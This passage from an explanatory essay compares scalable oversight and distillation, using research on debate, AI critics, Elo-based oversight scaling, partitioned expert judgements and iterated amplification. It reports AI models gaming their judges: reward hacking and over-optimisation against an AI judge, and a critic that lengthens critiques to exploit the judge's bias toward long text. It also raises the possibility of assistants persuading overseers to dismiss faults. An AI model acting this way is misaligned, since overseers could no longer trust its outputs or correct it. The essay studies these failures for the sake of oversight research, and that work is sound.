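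AI judges gained less than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but the drop was not statistically significant. The commercial models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so debate gave them little new information. Small models may be too weak to evaluate a strong model's arguments. If so, debate would help most when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. Carro and colleagues offer this only tentatively, since they did not deliberately vary the gap between judge and debaters.

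### Training with a critic

The judge in these experiments only chooses an answer. In the original proposal, the judge's choices also train the debaters, so the AI gets many chances to learn which arguments fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with mathematics problems. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. The researchers did not use the correct answers for training, but had them available to see when the judge was fooled.

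When the model trained against the judge alone, over-optimisation followed. The researchers then trained the same model to play a critic as well, which argued to the judge that the solution was wrong. If the judge gave the solver a score of r, the critic received 1 − r. The judge now stayed about as reliable as at the start. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers:

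performance gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%.

The gain in accuracy is small, but the solver kept most of it as training continued. This may matter more in practice, because a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but it also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated faults. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. All the participants were AIs, so the study provides little evidence about which tricks would work on people.

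### How far the gap can stretch

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tried to put a number on how oversight fares as the AI gets further ahead of its overseer. It measured the gap in Elo points, the system that chess players use for ratings. A player with a lead of d points should win a share of games equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in 11. At that gap, the study estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate. Three other games gave much lower rates, between 9% and 14%. One of them required the overseer to spot a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in computer code.

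These estimates come from games between language models, and even the one for debate may be too optimistic. Recchia and colleagues point out that the debate questions stayed equally difficult throughout. Stronger judges did better, but perhaps only because they already knew the answers. The judge's task did not get harder as the debaters got stronger, but in practice people will want to use stronger AI for harder questions. The councillor would presumably find it easier to judge a debate about the footbridge than one about a new type of suspension bridge, even with the same two debaters.

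### Confirmation bias when the AI is usually right

Consultancy experiments often have the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems are wrong less often, which makes their mistakes harder to suspect. Recchia and colleagues therefore told people that their AI was usually but not always right, and tested whether simple kinds of help made them better at spotting its errors. The questions each had two possible answers and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

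In the first study, 192 people discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right on three of them. The instructions recommended the tactics that had seemed to work in the 2022 experiment. People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always trusting the AI. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers, much like a debate with one turn each. This made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs a new test.

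The second study gave people more time and better tools. For each of 48 questions, 106 paid freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Ten other people, who searched the web without AI, averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

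After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The same happened in the part of the study that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. The councillor could make the same mistake. If she looks up the vehicle's weight, the bridge's length and the formula for the beams, and finds all three correct, she may trust the report more, despite the error on page 31.

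Better lists of points to check might still work. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, and a current model might write more useful ones. But the finding that research can strengthen a false belief is a serious problem for any method that leaves the final judgement to the user. It also exposes a gap in the evidence for debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no experiment in which people using an oversight method with a modern frontier model did better than people who simply read that model's best answer and its reasons. Carro and colleagues' later study did not fill this gap, because its single adviser argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others.

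### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert, even with plenty of time. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot identify a patient's illness but can rule out heart disease. The paper's method estimates an AI's accuracy from many such partial judgements.

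Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients, and each case has four possible diagnoses from four fields of medicine. For each patient, the researchers choose one of the four specialists at random and ask only whether the illness belongs to that specialist's field. About 250 will say yes, which settles the diagnosis. The other 750 will say no, which rules out one option. Suppose the AI had avoided the ruled-out option in 675 of those 750 cases, or 90%. If K is the number of options and q the share of cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out one, then

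accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2) = 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

The formula works because an AI that is right 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time. Each wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist ruled out, so the AI will pick that option in about 10% of cases.

Ruling out an option provides less information than naming the right one. Matching the precision of one full diagnosis takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy partial judgements, which is about 3.9 here, so the 750 specialists' refusals are worth about 194 full diagnoses. With ten possible illnesses, each full diagnosis would be worth about 12 refusals. Mistakes also have a larger effect, because the formula for accuracy multiplies q by three. If some specialists wrongly ruled out their own field and made q one point too low, the estimated accuracy would be three points too low.

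As with a random audit, the number of judgements this method needs depends on the precision required, not on the number of users. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between versions of an AI agent, so partial judgements can help improve a system as well as measure it. But the method requires a fixed list of answers that includes the right one, and a real patient may have two illnesses or one that nobody listed. It also measures average accuracy rather than whether each diagnosis is right. A patient whose case went only to the cardiologist would learn that the problem is not the heart, but would still not know whether to believe the AI's diagnosis.

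### Helping users say what they want

The councillor's difficulties may start before she reads the report, if her question was too vague. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, try to help people at this stage. Their example is someone with no training in software who asks an AI to build a website. The system works as follows:

1. It divides the request into a tree of smaller topics, such as the site's main functions and its appearance.
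2. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarises what it has learned and revises the topics still to come.
4. When no topics remain, it writes a requirements document, which tells a programmer or an AI what to build.

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement in alignment of up to 54%. To measure it, they had language models write a requirements document for each of 37 real websites, and treated that document as what the user wanted. DeepSeek-R1 played a non-expert user who had the document in mind but began with a short, vague request. Another model then counted how many of the original requirements appeared in the new document.

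| Model that wrote the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The 54% is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation, from 35.9% to 55.4%. It is the largest figure partly because ordinary conversation worked so badly with Gemini. The gain was about 19% over Gemini writing the document without asking anything. For Claude, the gain was 9% over ordinary conversation and under 4% over no conversation. The results for GPT-5 are the most convincing, since the small questions beat both alternatives by a third or more.

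These figures come from tests with a simulated user rather than real people. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert to use the system on ten cases. The documents got closer to the target as the person answered more questions, but the test did not compare the system with an ordinary conversation. The simulated user gave the same answer as human annotators 67.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 72.2% of the time, so it was a reasonable stand-in in that respect. But real users may get bored and stop before they reach the end of the tree, which the simulation does not capture.

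The researchers also trained the questioning model to get fewer "don't care" answers, which requires no expert. This raised the average score only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the original requirements document, which an ordinary user could not supply, raised it to 55.9%. So the non-expert's reactions helped somewhat in training, but most of the improvement came from information that only the researchers had.

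### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, raises a more basic problem in "Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?" (2023). A client who doesn't understand a problem doesn't know what to ask for, and so can't hand it to someone more capable and expect a good result. He was writing about AI safety research, but the councillor is in the same position. She asked how much weight the bridge could carry. If the real danger is that a flood could wash away its foundations, a perfect answer about weight will not protect anyone. A critic would look for faults in that answer, and two debaters would argue about whether it was right, but the foundations would not come up unless one of them went beyond her question.

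Guided questions answer part of this objection, because people often recognise what they need when they see it. If the system asked whether the bridge also had to survive floods, the councillor could say yes without knowing any engineering. A user hired by Zhou and colleagues wanted a tool that measures how fast websites load. The system asked what should count as "slow", which most people would not have thought to define, and offered the time until the main content appears, the time until the server first responds, or a recommended choice.

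But the user chose the recommended option, which gave the decision back to the AI that the user was supposed to be steering. That may have been sensible, since the AI probably knew more about website speed, but it meant that the conversation provided no check on the AI's judgement. The final document also left out two features in the target document: a way for other programs to use the tool, and a version that technical staff could run by typing commands. A user who has never heard of such features will not notice that nobody asked about them.

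Zhou and colleagues' main experiment could not test Wentworth's objection, which concerns a client who has not yet worked out what they want. The simulated user had the complete requirements from the start, so the experiment measured how well the questions drew them out. A better test would give people a goal, such as making a bridge safe, and have engineers judge whether the finished request covered what mattered.

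Engineers could also help beforehand by listing what clients usually forget to ask about, such as foundations and floods. An engineer could write the list in perhaps a day, and every council could use it. This would work for footbridges because engineers have seen many of them fail. In the kind of research Wentworth had in mind, people do not yet know what such a list should contain.

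## How distillation and scalable oversight differ

The same expert work can serve both distillation and scalable oversight, so telling them apart takes an exact definition of each. For example, an engineer's list of questions that councils forget to ask would serve distillation by recording what the engineer already knew. It would also serve scalable oversight, because a councillor could use it to judge a report that she could not judge alone.

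Call the expert E, and write E(x) for the expert's verdict on an output x, such as "sound" or "unsound". Distillation builds a cheap imitation of E, called D. It succeeds to the extent that D(x) = E(x) for outputs that played no part in the training. Scalable oversight, in its usual sense, gives E some help and so builds an aided judge, J. It succeeds if

P(J(x) is correct) > P(E(x) is correct).

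A developer can test D using only more of E's verdicts. To test J, the developer needs a standard beyond E, such as an answer key, a better-qualified expert or a record of what happened later.

The two tests can rank the same judges in opposite orders. Suppose E is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. An imitation that matches 90% of E's verdicts, equally often when E is right and when E is wrong, is itself right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A perfect judge would match only 80% of E's verdicts, because it would disagree whenever E was wrong. Anyone who scored both by agreement with E would choose the imitation.

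| | Distillation | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Hours of people who can judge the work | People who can judge the work at all |
| Where the judgement comes from | Verdicts, comments or criteria the expert has already given | A person who weighs an AI's critiques, arguments or partial answers |
| What limits quality | The expert's consistent mistakes, and cases the expert never saw | How well the person can tell good help from bad |
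| Typical failure | Over-optimisation against the imitation | Confidence in a wrong answer that the help made persuasive |
| How to test success | Agreement with the expert on new cases | Accuracy against a standard the person could not have supplied |
| Who benefits | Users whose questions the expert could have answered | People who must judge work beyond them, and users of AI trained on their verdicts |

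### Four cases

A dermatologist with a million patients, each of whom sends her one photograph of a mole a year, would need about 33,000 hours a year to read them at two minutes each. She can already judge the moles but doesn't have the time, so the patients need distillation. She could label 5,000 photographs in about 170 hours, and a developer could train a model on 4,000 of them and test it on the rest. An AI critic might help her judge difficult moles better, but she would still have a million photographs to read.

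With enough biopsy results, the developer could train the model on those instead of on the expert's opinion, since a biopsy usually settles whether a mole was cancerous. The model might then outperform her, but it would have learned from the biopsy results.

If an AI writes a 900-page proof that no mathematician can check, there is no expert verdict to imitate, and a model trained on mathematicians' impressions of the proof would learn what impresses mathematicians. They would need scalable oversight, such as the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which one AI would defend the proof and another would attack it by naming a step that fails. A mathematician may be able to judge that step even if she can't check the whole proof. If the attacker names no step, she learns only that this attacker found nothing.

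Nobody can use that proof to test the method, because nobody knows whether it is correct. Researchers would have to plant errors in proofs that mathematicians understand, measure how often debate exposes them, and hope that the rate holds for the proof they don't understand. (If an AI can rewrite the proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, and people need only confirm that it proves the right theorem.)

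A safety analysis for a chemical plant might take an expert forty hours to check. If there is only one analysis, the company should pay for the forty hours. If there are a thousand a year, the experts need help before anyone tries to distil their judgement. Fifty full checks would take 2,000 hours, and a model trained on only fifty verdicts might learn a superficial pattern, such as that good analyses have long appendices. If an AI critic picks out ten doubtful passages in each analysis and the expert spends 24 minutes on each passage, she finishes in four hours, and the same 2,000 hours produce 500 verdicts for training a model. She can also check a few randomly chosen analyses in full to find out what the quicker check misses.

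A student with no legal training might use an AI critic to judge an AI's advice about her tenancy. This is scalable oversight because the student is the judge and needs help, even though a housing lawyer could probably judge the advice at once. Lawyers supply the standard for testing her judgments, as in a sandwiching experiment. But if a developer trained the critic on lawyers' comments, the critic itself is a product of distillation. Tutor CoPilot combined distillation and scalable oversight in the same way, with tutors in the student's place. The critic's developer would have to test whether it finds the faults that lawyers find, and separately whether the student judges better with it, since even a good critic may not help a student who can't tell which of its objections matter.

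### Whether the difference is only one of cost

The forty-hour analysis is close to what Shlegeris considers the central use of scalable oversight, saving human time on judgements that people could eventually make. He argues that researchers should imagine they can judge a couple of outputs themselves, but only slowly and at great expense. He compares this to writing jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. Researchers can write them, but each takes so long that they can't change a model and quickly test it on a new batch.

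He thinks this case is central because he expects much of the risk from AI to come from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. A project that spent its whole budget examining one dangerous action by such a model would very probably recognise the danger, but it might not in the time it has for each action. In reply to a reader, he adds that overseers only need to know how good the AI's answer to a problem is, not what the best answer would be.

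This view exposes a weakness in the definition, because "the expert alone" will often reach different verdicts with forty hours than with one. A model that reproduces the forty-hour expert's verdicts in seconds is a distillation of that expert, but it is also more accurate than the one-hour expert, who may be the only judge available to a busy company. Ye and Benton, citing Shlegeris, place their own method within scalable oversight for this reason.

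They can reasonably use the label, since the term has no settled meaning. But once the expert and the time are fixed, the two methods still differ in how they can be tested. A developer can find out how good the imitation is by asking E₄₀ for more verdicts. The mathematician can't provide such a check for the 900-page proof without help, even with unlimited time. Ye and Benton's experiments are also more like the dermatologist's case than the proof. The stronger model that played the expert also scored the results, so the experiments could not have detected whether a trained model had become a better judge of stories than the stronger model.

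### Whether an imitation can beat its expert

Even if the test of distillation is agreement with the expert, the resulting model can sometimes be more accurate than the expert. Psychologists found examples long before language models existed. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) analysed when a mathematical model of a clinician's judgements will predict better than the clinician. *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of forecasting research, describes how to build such a model by fitting a formula that predicts the expert's forecasts from the information the expert used. In eleven comparisons with experts' unaided judgement, the formulas were more accurate in eight and less accurate in one. A formula applies the expert's rules more consistently than a tired expert does.

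*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same effect in models that imitate people. Such a model gives every possible answer a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1 it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose that a doctor gives the right diagnosis 70% of the time in every kind of case, and that her mistakes are random. A model that imitates her perfectly is also right 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, but near 0 it is right almost every time, because the right diagnosis is always the one she gives most often.

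Zhang and colleagues proved that if every expert is equally likely to label each case, a model that imitates them can't beat the best expert when sampled at a temperature of 1. At low temperatures it can, even with only one expert, if the expert's mistakes are random. The researchers then trained one model on human chess games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both models played at a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was near 0. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The researchers link this to a lack of diversity in its data.

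Averaging can remove many of the mistakes that experts make independently. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 experts who each had only about 20% of a set of invented facts right. A small language model trained on what they wrote got more than 80% right. But the simulation made each expert's errors independent of the others', and averaging entrenches mistakes that experts share. If 60 of 100 doctors share a mistaken belief, a model that always gives the most common verdict will always be wrong, whereas a doctor chosen at random would be right 40% of the time.

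Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways an imitation can surpass its sources. People may write more about what they know, as lawyers do about law, so that better-informed answers outnumber the others in the training data. A model may also combine what different people know. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, the model may be able to say where the company's founder was born, although neither expert could.

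An imitation can therefore do better than the expert by removing the expert's random mistakes, but imitation does not correct mistakes that the expert makes every time. Agreement with the expert also cannot show that an imitation has become better than the expert. The forecasting studies could show this because they had the actual outcomes, and the chess experiment could because games have winners.

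### Aid the judge, distil the aided judge, repeat

Iterated amplification combines the two methods. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. If M₁ is a model that imitates the human alone, each later model imitates the human working with the one before:

Mₙ₊₁ = imitation of Amp(Mₙ).

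Amplification is the scalable oversight part because it helps the human, and imitation is the distillation part. If the human consults two copies of the model in each round and every imitation is perfect, Mₙ does the work of a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people. M₁₀ would do the work of 1,023 people, although only one person took part.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the method for tasks that no one person can judge, and used the design of a public transport system as an example. Suppose that a planner has already trained M₁ to answer small questions, such as what a tram line would cost to build or how many people would use it. Two rounds could then go like this:

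1. The planner considers whether one line is worth building. She asks M₁ about cost, passengers and disruption, and weighs the answers. M₂ learns to give her conclusion about a line directly.
2. She compares two whole networks. She asks M₂ about each line in them, and weighs those answers. M₃ learns to compare networks directly.

M₃ now answers a question that would have overwhelmed the planner at the start. But suppose she always forgets the cost of maintenance. M₁'s estimates omit it, M₂ approves lines that are expensive to run, and M₃ selects the network with more of them. The omission is also harder to find by then, because M₃ gives its answer without a breakdown. Christiano and colleagues point out that training discards the breakdown and that the final model may solve the problem in an entirely different way.

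Random errors also carry over, as one of their test problems shows. A rule moves each of 64 items to another item's place, and the task is to find where an item ends up after a given number of moves. For four moves, the aided judge asks the model where the item is after two moves, then where two more moves take it. Suppose the model is right on 98% of two-move questions and mistakes never cancel out. The aided judge is then right on 96.0% of four-move questions (0.98²). If the next model reproduces 99% of those correct answers, it is right on 95.1%. After another round, on eight-move questions, the aided judge is right 90.4% of the time and the model trained to imitate it 89.5%, so the error rate has risen from 2% to 10.5% in two rounds.

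Christiano and colleagues observed both losses in their experiments. The model was always less accurate than the aided judge it was imitating, and the aided judge did slightly worse on each level of difficulty than the model on the level below. The losses did not ruin the results, probably because the models kept training at every level, which steadily reduced mistakes at the lower levels. On five such problems, amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break a question down, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers.

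But in these experiments a fixed program took the human's place, and it always broke questions down correctly. The experiments therefore include random errors by the model but no mistakes like the planner forgetting maintenance. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real problems.

Iterated amplification resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that searched ahead to find better moves than its first guess and then learned to guess those moves. Every game of Go has a winner, which provides an outside standard. In iterated amplification, the only standard is how the human divides questions and combines the answers. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, hoped the result would be "a totally automated system" for composite tasks that began with no direct training signal, but nobody will have an independent score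 to show whether the system has achieved this.

*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* makes a related objection to all oversight that uses AI assistants, calling the safety argument somewhat circular. A new system is considered safe because a safe assistant helped check it, but nobody has yet built the first safe assistant. Iterated amplification partly answers this, since it starts from a person without any assistant, but each imitation still has to preserve what was good about the judge it copies. A comment under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) calls making the imitation step safe the hardest challenge of the approach.

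The same post on scalable oversight suggests deploying a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI help. This safeguard would stop an assistant from persuading people to dismiss a fault they had noticed themselves, but it would not catch a fault that people cannot see without help and that the assistant also misses.

### A weak critic for a stronger model

A method from June 2026 is hard to place on either side. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, use a weak model to criticise a stronger one. The critic need not know the right answer, only suggest a useful direction, such as checking a condition that the answer has ignored. Training repeats these steps:

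1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer in the light of the criticism.
3. A filter keeps a criticism only if the revised answer is correct and the criticism was relevant and useful.
4. The strong model learns to write without the criticism as it would have written with it.

The researchers first tried the criticism without any training, using critics about a quarter of the strong model's size. In the columns for 16 tries, a question counts as solved if any of 16 answers is right:

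| Test | One try, alone | One try, with critic | 16 tries, alone | 16 tries, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The mathematics critic solved only 40% of the problems by itself on one try, so a weaker model does seem able to help a stronger one. However, the gain was only 3.3 points, or two of the 60 problems. The comparison also favours the critic, because the model working alone could not revise its answers. When the researchers reused criticisms that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, the score for instructions with 16 tries was still 88.0%, so much of the gain on instructions may have come from the chance to revise. On the science questions, the harmful criticisms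 wiped out the gain, so the content of the criticism mattered more there.

Training improved results in both areas where the researchers tried it, but not steadily. Average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.1%, dropped to 64.8%, then recovered to 68.7%. On 121 science questions kept out of training, a smaller model's score rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end.

The method looks like scalable oversight because the critic is weaker than the model it guides. But nobody's judgement improves, since the critic ends up no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than it was at the start. The last step distils the strong model's own behaviour under criticism rather than an expert's verdicts. The standard comes from the filter, which depends on being able to check whether the revised answer is correct. This filter could not work on the 900-page proof, although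 Jin and colleagues present their work as suited to settings where reliable labels may be unavailable. It could work for the dermatologist's photographs if there were biopsy results to check against, but a developer with those results could also train on them directly.

### Knowing the user and answering for the advice

Suppose both methods succeed for the dermatologist's million patients. A model agrees with her on 99% of photographs, and an AI critic helps patients question its verdicts. Both improve the judgement of x, the photograph a patient chose to send. But a doctor who has looked after the same man for ten years does much of her work before there is a photograph and after there is a verdict. She asks to see his back, because he can't see it himself. She remembers that his father had skin cancer. When he misses his biopsy, she calls him, because she knows he puts off anything to do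 with hospitals.

A developer can build some of this into a product, with software that asks every patient about family history, stores the answers and sends reminders. But the doctor also has a duty to this particular man, and she has to explain herself to him, and perhaps to a regulator, if her advice was bad. Neither an accurate imitation of her judgement nor a critic takes on that duty, and a critic may leave the man with more of the responsibility by helping him judge the advice for himself.

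The number of people needed for this work still grows with the number of patients. If one doctor could know and be responsible for 2,000 patients, a million patients would need 500 doctors, even if a model read every photograph.
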